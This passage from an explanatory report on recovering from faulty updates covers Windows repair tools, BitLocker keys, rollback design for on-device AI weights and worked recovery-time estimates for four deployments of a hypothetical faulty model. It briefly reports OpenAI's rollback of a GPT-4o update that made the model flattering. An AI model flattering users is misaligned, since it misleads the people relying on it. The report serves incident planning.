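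CrowdStrike sells mainly to organisations, so the feature is off on the computers most like those that crashed in 2024. An administrator has to turn on both the search for fixes and the automatic repair, choose how often to search, and store the Wi-Fi name and password in advance. Administrators would usually apply these settings through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices, but Microsoft warned that the settings would not reach PCs that way until a correction it expected in March 2026.

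Disk encryption should be less of an obstacle than in 2024. Microsoft's *BitLocker recovery overview* says that when a PC enters the recovery environment automatically after failed starts, its security chip can unlock the disk after confirming that nobody has altered that environment. Quick Machine Recovery builds on the same automatic repair, so it presumably needs no recovery key in that case.

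Microsoft is unlikely to fix a fault that affects only one company. For these cases, its *Recovery Remote Management Overview* (2026) describes how a company's management service can run its own repair programs inside the recovery environment. An IT department could use this to delete a bad file from 2,000 laptops without asking Microsoft, if it had set up the service beforehand.

### Restoring or reinstalling the whole PC

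Two newer Windows features work without a fix for the particular fault. One of them, point-in-time restore, returns the entire PC, including the user's files, to a snapshot on its own disk. According to Microsoft's *Point-in-time restore for Windows is generally available*, the feature was released in June 2026, and by default Windows takes a snapshot every day and keeps it for up to 72 hours.

On 19 July 2024, restoring a snapshot from the previous day would have removed the bad file, along with up to a day's work that existed only on that PC. But Vargas (2025), in *Scalable Windows Resiliency with new recovery tools*, lists entering the BitLocker recovery key as a step, at least in the preview version, so many users would still have been stuck there. Vargas also warns that the restored PC may still not start. A PC that crashed on a Friday might have no usable snapshot left if nobody reached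 it until Tuesday.

Cloud rebuild reinstalls Windows and its drivers over the internet. Sweezy (2026) reports in *New Windows 11 Cloud Recovery Restores PCs And Drivers* that it works without a USB stick, even when the PC can't start. It makes sense as a last resort, since deleting one file is much quicker than reinstalling an operating system.

### When the recovery environment failed

In October 2025 a Windows security update broke part of the repair system. Microsoft's *October 14, 2025—KB5066835 (OS Builds 26200.6899 and 26100.6899)* (2025) records that USB keyboards and mice stopped working in the recovery environment after the update. They still worked in Windows, so most people would not have noticed the fault until they needed a repair. Petri's *Windows 11 Update Fixes USB Mouse and Keyboard Issues in Recovery Mode* reports that the fault affected both current versions of Windows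 11 and Windows Server 2025, and that Microsoft acknowledged it on 19 October.

Microsoft released a fix the next day, six days after the faulty update. PCs that could still start Windows just had to install it. For those that couldn't, Tom's Hardware lists Microsoft's workarounds: a touchscreen, a keyboard with a PS/2 plug, or a USB recovery drive. Companies could also start the machines over the network.

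Patch My PC, a company that makes software for IT administrators, asked what would have happened if this fault had coincided with the CrowdStrike crashes. Technicians could not have opened the menus or typed a recovery key on most desktop PCs. A PC with Quick Machine Recovery fully switched on might still have recovered, because that process needs no keyboard. On a PC with the default single search, the user would have been left at a menu they couldn't operate.

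The main lesson of this case is that vendors should test the recovery environment as well as the normal system with every update. An organisation also needs a second way into its machines that doesn't rely on the same software as the first.

### Remote access and recovery keys

Hardware remote management lets administrators work on a crashed machine without visiting it. Most servers and some business PCs have a small separate controller that keeps working when the operating system has crashed, as long as the machine has power and a network connection. An administrator can use it to see the screen, type, restart the machine and start it from a disk image stored elsewhere. Intel sells a version for PCs under the name vPro.

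With this equipment, an administrator could have done the whole July 2024 repair from a desk, including typing the recovery key. If all of Delta's 40,000 servers had supported remote management and each repair had taken five minutes, 100 administrators would still have needed about 33 hours. A script could have shortened this considerably.

Remote management only helps if someone set it up before the fault occurred, and it is less useful for a laptop on home Wi-Fi. It is also attractive to attackers because it gives control over the machine from beneath the operating system. Organisations therefore often put it on a separate network, but that network also has to keep working during an outage, which Facebook's emergency connection failed to do in 2021.

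Recovery keys also need to be saved in advance. Microsoft's *BitLocker recovery process* recommends storing them in Active Directory, which usually runs on the organisation's own servers, or in Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud equivalent. It warns that this backup may not happen automatically. Administrators can prevent the worst case, a locked disk whose key nobody has, by forbidding BitLocker to encrypt a disk until it has backed up the key.

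The cloud copy of the keys should stay reachable when the organisation's own servers crash, and by default employees can look up their own keys on a phone. But the keys are unreachable if signing in to the cloud depends on a crashed server. At least one administrator account should therefore be able to sign in without that server, and someone should test this periodically.

A printed list of keys avoids this problem but can go out of date. Some organisations have each PC replace its recovery key after use, so the list may be wrong for every machine that has needed repair since it was printed. Anyone who steals the list and a laptop can also read the laptop's disk.

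### Anti-rollback protection

Some devices block older versions of their software even when the vendor wants to go back to one. Suppose version 7 of a phone's software has a flaw that lets a thief get past the lock screen, and version 8 fixes it. Version 7 still has the vendor's digital signature, so a thief could install it and use the flaw. *Anti-rollback protection* prevents this by storing the lowest version number the phone will accept where ordinary software can't change it, and rejecting anything lower.

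If version 8 then crashes the camera, the same protection stops the vendor from reinstalling version 7. If the phone raises its minimum version to 8 as soon as it installs version 8, it also can't start version 7 from the other slot. It should raise the minimum only after version 8 has started successfully.

Microsoft leaves security fixes out of Known Issue Rollback because the old code is usually easier to attack. A faulty security fix therefore cannot be undone as quickly.

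The usual way out is to release the old content under a new number. The vendor takes version 7, adds the fix for the lock screen and publishes the result as version 9. To do this quickly, it needs:

- the exact files or source code of the old version, and tools that can still build it;
- access to the signing key, which companies rightly make hard to use;
- a list of the security fixes made since, so that it can put them back;
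- a test that the old code can read data saved by the faulty version;
- an update channel that still works on the affected devices.

The vendor can avoid some of this work by giving each release two numbers, an ordinary version number and a security number that rises only when a release fixes a serious vulnerability. The device checks only the security number, so most releases can still be rolled back simply. The vendor has to build a special release only when a rollback would undo a security fix.

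AI weights are easier to re-release than program code because they are data and don't need to be rebuilt. The vendor can sign the old file again with a higher version number. But rollback protection checks only that number, so it would accept old weights that lack a security fix, such as training to resist a trick that makes the model reveal private messages.

### What suits AI models on devices

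For an on-device model, the most useful measure is to keep the previous weights on the device until the new ones have proved reliable. Chrome deletes the old version of Gemini Nano, so going back to it requires another download of about 4 GB. If the old weights were still on the disk, Google could send a flag of a few bytes, and each computer could switch back on receiving it, without needing an unmetered connection. This would come close to central rollback for every device that is online.

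Storing a second version of a 4 GB model takes about 3% of the space on a 128 GB phone, or 1.6% on a 256 GB laptop. That is similar to the space Microsoft allows for restore points, which by default can use 2% of the disk, or about 5 GB on that laptop. Only one version of the model has to be in working memory at a time.

Since Android 11, phones have saved space by storing only the changed blocks of the system instead of two full copies, according to aospbooks, an unofficial guide to Android. This saves less space with models than with ordinary software, because retraining can change nearly every weight slightly, so almost every block would differ. If the vendor changes only an adapter, which may take up only a few tens of megabytes, a phone could keep several old adapters along with the base model they fit.

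How long a device should keep the old weights depends on how long it takes to find faults. OpenAI began restoring the old GPT-4o four days after it started releasing the flattering version, so a 72-hour limit like that of Windows restore points would have been too short for the first users who received the update. A limit of several weeks seems more sensible for a model, with an exception for devices that are nearly out of storage.

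The device also can't use failed starts as the signal to switch, because a model that gets names wrong still loads normally. The vendor has to detect the fault from complaints, tests or samples that users agree to share, and then change the flag. The flag should let the vendor switch one feature back without the others, since an update may improve translation but make summaries worse.

Bundling AI models with other fixes makes such choices harder. Microsoft's *October 20, 2025—KB5070773 (OS Builds 26200.6901 and 26100.6901) Out-of-band* (2025) lists new versions of four AI components, including one for image search, in the same release that repaired the keyboards. A vendor that wants to let customers refuse a faulty model should let them install the repair without it.

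If neither version of the model is acceptable, the product needs a way to work without one. A simple fallback is worse than a good model but much better than a product that stops working. Apple could show the BBC's original headline. A photo app can search by date and place, a heating controller can follow a fixed timetable, and an antivirus program can still compare files with a list of known malware.

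A fallback like this takes little storage, but engineers have to maintain it. If the heating controller's timetable has gone unused for three years, it may refer to a sensor that newer models lack. The vendor can find such faults by switching the AI off on a few test devices before each release. For some products, no simple substitute is good enough. Without automatic braking, a car depends on the driver to notice danger and brake, and a robotaxi without its driving model can do little more than stop.

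## How would the same fault play out in different deployments?

How much any of these measures helps depends on which part of the recovery takes longest. Someone planning an emergency exercise can estimate this by adding up the five stages:

total time = detection + decision + withdrawal at the source + reaching the running copies + repair of damage

The total is smaller if stages overlap, for example if one office is already repairing damage while technicians are still working at another.

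Suppose a developer updates a model that decides which files are malware, and the new version mistakes some harmless files for malware. The model is used in four ways:

- A security program on office PCs removes a file that Windows needs, so the PCs no longer start.
- A hosted service screens documents sent to companies, and puts some harmless ones in quarantine without telling anyone.
- An on-device version does the same on 100 million home PCs, which otherwise work normally.
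- A bank has fine-tuned the model on its own documents and runs the result on its own servers.

### PCs that no longer start

In this hypothetical example, the fault disables 40,000 PCs at one organisation, the number that Delta's chief executive said the airline had to reset by hand. Each repair takes 15 minutes, and 200 technicians work 12 hours a day.

40,000 × 0.25 hours = 10,000 hours

10,000 ÷ (200 × 12) = 4.2 days

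Published repair times can replace the 15-minute figure. At the hospital group Mass General Brigham, the CrowdStrike repair took 15 to 20 minutes per computer, according to Healthcare Brew (2024). At 20 minutes each, the 40,000 PCs would take 5.6 days. TechSpot reports that Grant Thornton Australia needed three to five minutes per PC because it scanned its recovery keys as barcodes. At that rate, the job would take 0.8 to 1.4 days, though a planner would need to add time for walking between machines.

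Now assume that one PC in ten lacks its recovery key and takes two hours.

36,000 × 0.25 + 4,000 × 2 = 17,000 hours, or 7.1 days

The PCs without keys are 10% of the total but take 47% of the work. If more than one PC in nine lacked its key, those PCs would take more than half the work. Finding half the missing keys beforehand would save a day and a half, about as much time as hiring 50 more technicians would save.

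The order of repairs matters too. The organisation loses about 89,000 PC-days of use if technicians repair the easy PCs first, and about 194,000 if they start with the hard ones, because 36,000 people then wait while technicians work on 4,000 machines. A machine that others depend on, such as the server that holds the recovery keys, is worth repairing early even if it is hard to fix.

Real recoveries from the CrowdStrike crashes took both more and less than 7.1 days. HealthLeaders quoted a prediction at the time that reaching every machine would take "upwards of a week" at some larger or understaffed health facilities. CNH, which makes farm machinery, was fully operational after 72 hours with 100 IT staff, according to Kell (2024). At the assumed pace, that many people could repair 14,400 machines in that time. Several US states' chief information officers said they needed no more than 24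 hours, according to Route Fifty's *What states learned from the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

Many of the faster recoveries were probably fast largely because restarting fixed PCs without a technician. If only one PC in twelve needed a technician, as at ECU Health, 200 technicians could finish the manual repairs across all 40,000 PCs in a little over four hours. Restarting wouldn't help in this scenario, because the security program has removed a file that Windows needs.

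The calculation also assumes that technicians can get to every PC. The Duke Chronicle (2024) reports that IT staff at Duke University had restored nearly two-thirds of computers by noon on the first day. At the university's health system, 18,000 computers crashed, and just under 1,000 non-clinical machines still needed repair on 24 July, five days later. Becker's Hospital Review gives the example of laptops whose owners were on holiday. Hiring more technicians would not have sped up those repairs.

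### The hosted service

For the hosted service, we assume the rollback takes one day to reach the running copies, as in OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o. The work doesn't grow with the number of users as hand repair does. A service with twice as many users needs more servers, but engineers can roll them back with the same commands.

The time it takes to detect a fault is much harder to estimate. OpenAI began its rollback four days after it started releasing the update, but it says that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". The company released the update anyway because the automatic tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

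Monitoring programs often miss faults in hosted AI. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Part of the gap may be because 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. Their monitors also raised more false alarms, 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

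AI incidents also took longer to contain, averaging 1.12 time units against 0.65 for ordinary cloud incidents. Microsoft does not disclose the length of a unit, but a planner can use the ratio. If a company's ordinary cloud incidents take ten hours to contain, about 17 hours is a reasonable first guess for an AI incident.

### The on-device version

Assume that 70% of the home PCs check for updates on any given day, and that each day's chance is independent of the last. After *t* days, the share with the corrected model is

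1 − 0.3ᵗ

This gives 70% after one day, 91% after two and 97.3% after three. The remaining 2.7% is still 2.7 million PCs.

*Software Updates Strategies* (2022) reports that Sarabi and colleagues used a curve of the same form, the geometric distribution, to model users' delays in updating Chrome, Firefox and two other programs. The curve treats all PCs alike, but a PC that misses Monday's update because it is in a cupboard will probably miss Tuesday's too.

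Suppose instead that three-quarters of the PCs have a 90% chance of checking each day and the rest have a 10% chance. On average, 70% still check on the first day, but most of the PCs that haven't checked by then are in the slow group. Reaching 97.3% then takes three weeks instead of three days.

| Days since the correction | Every PC has a 70% chance each day | Fast and slow groups | Half of the remaining PCs update each week |
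|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 9% |
| 2 | 91% | 79% | 18% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 82% | 26% |
| 7 | 99.98% | 88% | 50% |
| 21 | Over 99.99% | 97.3% | 87.5% |

The last column uses a rate from *Quantifying Users' Beliefs about Software Updates* (2018), which cites records showing that only about half of Android users installed a new version of an app within a week. That figure is old, and automatic updates should be faster. Some software is updated more slowly. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) takes 100 days as the typical time for half of all users to install a security patch. At that rate, only 2% of PCs would be repaired after three days.

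In practice, updates often take a long time to reach the last users. In *Quantification of deviations from rationality with heavy-tails in human dynamics*, Maillart, Sornette and colleagues (2010) used Google's logs to track how many people kept using each of 44 browser versions after a newer one came out. The share on the old version typically fell fast at first and then very slowly. For one Firefox version, it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*t*. On that curve, reaching 1% takes 100 times as long as reaching 10%. For some versions, the share seemed to be levelling off above zero, which suggests that some people would never update.

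Maillart and colleagues attribute this to how people prioritize their tasks. Someone with more tasks than time keeps putting off the update and may never install it. A model that updates automatically avoids this problem, but it still can't update while the PC is switched off.

A planner should assume a lower repair rate for smart-home devices than for PCs. *Software Update Practices on Smart Home IoT Devices* (2022), a preliminary study, found that these devices update more slowly than general-purpose computers. Manufacturers' updates also didn't always contain the latest software, so a device might install an update and still lack the fix.

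The size of the download can also slow the recovery. Sending a 4 GB model to 100 million PCs means sending 400 petabytes. If 70% of the PCs downloaded it on the first day, the vendor's servers would have to send an average of 26 terabits a second. At an assumed limit of 5 terabits a second, reaching all 100 million PCs would take at least 7.4 days, however often they checked for updates. Replacing only an adapter, assumed to be 40 MB, would take less than two hours at that speed.

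### The bank's fine-tuned model

The bank has to wait for a corrected base model and then repeat its fine-tuning. If preparing the data and retraining take one to three days, and testing the result on the bank's documents takes four to 14, the work takes 5 to 17 days in all. Switching the bank's own servers takes perhaps another day. If the bank has kept an earlier fine-tuned model without the fault, it can return to that one in about a day and retrain without hurry.

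All this assumes that somebody at the bank is responsible for the model. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests what happens when nobody is. Ollama is a program for running open-weight models on your own computer or server. The researchers scanned the internet every day for a year for publicly accessible copies of Ollama and recorded each one's version.

Researchers chose five security fixes for Ollama, which runs AI models, and tracked the addresses of internet-exposed servers that still lacked each one. By the end, only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded at the same address, and 30% to 65% had disappeared. Some of those that disappeared may have upgraded and moved to a new address, and people who leave a server open to the whole internet are probably less careful than most. The fixes were also for Ollama, not for the models it runs. Still, a planner should assume that very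 few copies that nobody manages will receive a correction.

A recovery can also look better than it is. In Xu and colleagues' data, the share of copies without the most recent of the five fixes fell from 61% to 41% in two months, mostly because old servers went offline and new ones started with newer software, not because anyone repaired the old ones. During an exercise, staff should therefore track each affected machine by name and not rely on the percentage that is up to date.

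### The four recoveries compared

The table uses the seven-day case for hand repair. "Assumed" marks numbers that a planner should replace with their own.

| Stage | PCs that won't start | Hosted service | On-device version | Bank's fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and decision | 78 minutes, including withdrawal (CrowdStrike) | 4 days (GPT-4o) | 4 days (assumed) | 4 days (assumed) |
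| Withdrawal and a good version ready | Included above | Included below | 1 day (assumed) | 1 day (assumed) |
| Reaching the running copies | 7.1 days (from assumed numbers) | 1 day (GPT-4o) | 3 days for 97.3%, or 21 with a slow group (from assumed rates) | 6 to 18 days, including retraining and tests (assumed) |
| Repair of damage | 1 day (assumed) | 2 days (assumed) | 2 days (assumed) | 2 days (assumed) |
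| Total | About 8 days | 7 days | 10 or 28 days | 13 to 25 days |

The one day allowed for repairing the PCs includes the work needed after they restart. In 2024, Delta said that after it had repaired and rebooted each system by hand, its applications needed more time to synchronise. In the other three deployments, staff have to go through the quarantine and release the harmless documents.

The total time is similar for the hosted service and the office PCs, but the delays come at different stages. Staff notice within minutes that a PC won't start, but most then wait days for a repair. The hosted service still handles most documents correctly, and more than half of its seven days pass before anyone decides to act.

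### When the hosted fault does more harm

If the easy repairs are done first, the average office worker loses 2.2 days, or about 18 working hours, assuming eight-hour days and no other computer to use. Suppose the hosted service wrongly quarantines one document per worker per week, and each takes two hours to track down or replace. The hosted fault would have to go unnoticed for nine weeks to take up as much of a worker's time as the crash.

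If restarting had fixed most of the PCs, and the average worker had lost only four hours, the hosted fault would cause the greater loss after two weeks. Hosted faults have lasted longer than that. Anthropic corrected the misrouting of Claude requests 30 days after it began. InfoQ reports that the drop in quality at first looked like normal variation.

Engineers can take a while to find a fault even when they are looking for it. When Claude Code began discarding the model's earlier reasoning in March 2026, Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code along with the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

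Late detection can also make the damage harder to repair. If the hosted service deletes quarantined documents after 30 days, staff who discover the fault in week six can no longer recover those quarantined in the first week.

### Assumptions to vary in an exercise

The exercise should begin with the first complaints, before anyone has diagnosed the fault. Bruce (2024) reports in *The questions health system CIOs have after the global IT outage* that when his hospitals' computers failed in July 2024, the chief digital officer of Duke's health system first thought of ransomware. For the hosted service, the organisers could mix a few reports of missing documents into a normal day's support requests and see how long staff take to connect them.

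The recovery keys may be unreachable, as TechTarget reports some were in 2024. If all 40,000 PCs, rather than only one in ten, take two hours each, the repair needs 80,000 hours of work, or 33 days. The organisers could declare the key directory offline and ask staff to obtain ten keys another way.

If the provider of the hosted service has deleted the old version's weights and needs an assumed 14 days to train and test a correction, the total rises from seven days to 21. In the meantime, staff would have to decide whether to screen documents another way or keep using the faulty service.

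Repairs may take longer if some staff work remotely. The Journal of AHIMA, which covers health records management, reports that some remote workers could not use their computers until the week after the CrowdStrike crashes. Suppose 4,000 of the 36,000 PCs with keys are in people's homes, and a technician needs an hour on the phone for each instead of 15 minutes. That adds 3,000 hours and raises the total repair time from 7.1 days to 8.3.

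The update channel may be down, for example because the faulty model quarantined the program that downloads its updates. If this happened on 1% of the 100 million home PCs, a million machines would need repair by hand. At 15 minutes each, that is 250,000 hours, or 104 days for the 200 technicians, without counting travel to a million homes. The vendor would have to write instructions that owners could follow themselves, and can test these in an exercise by giving them to a few people from outside the IT department.
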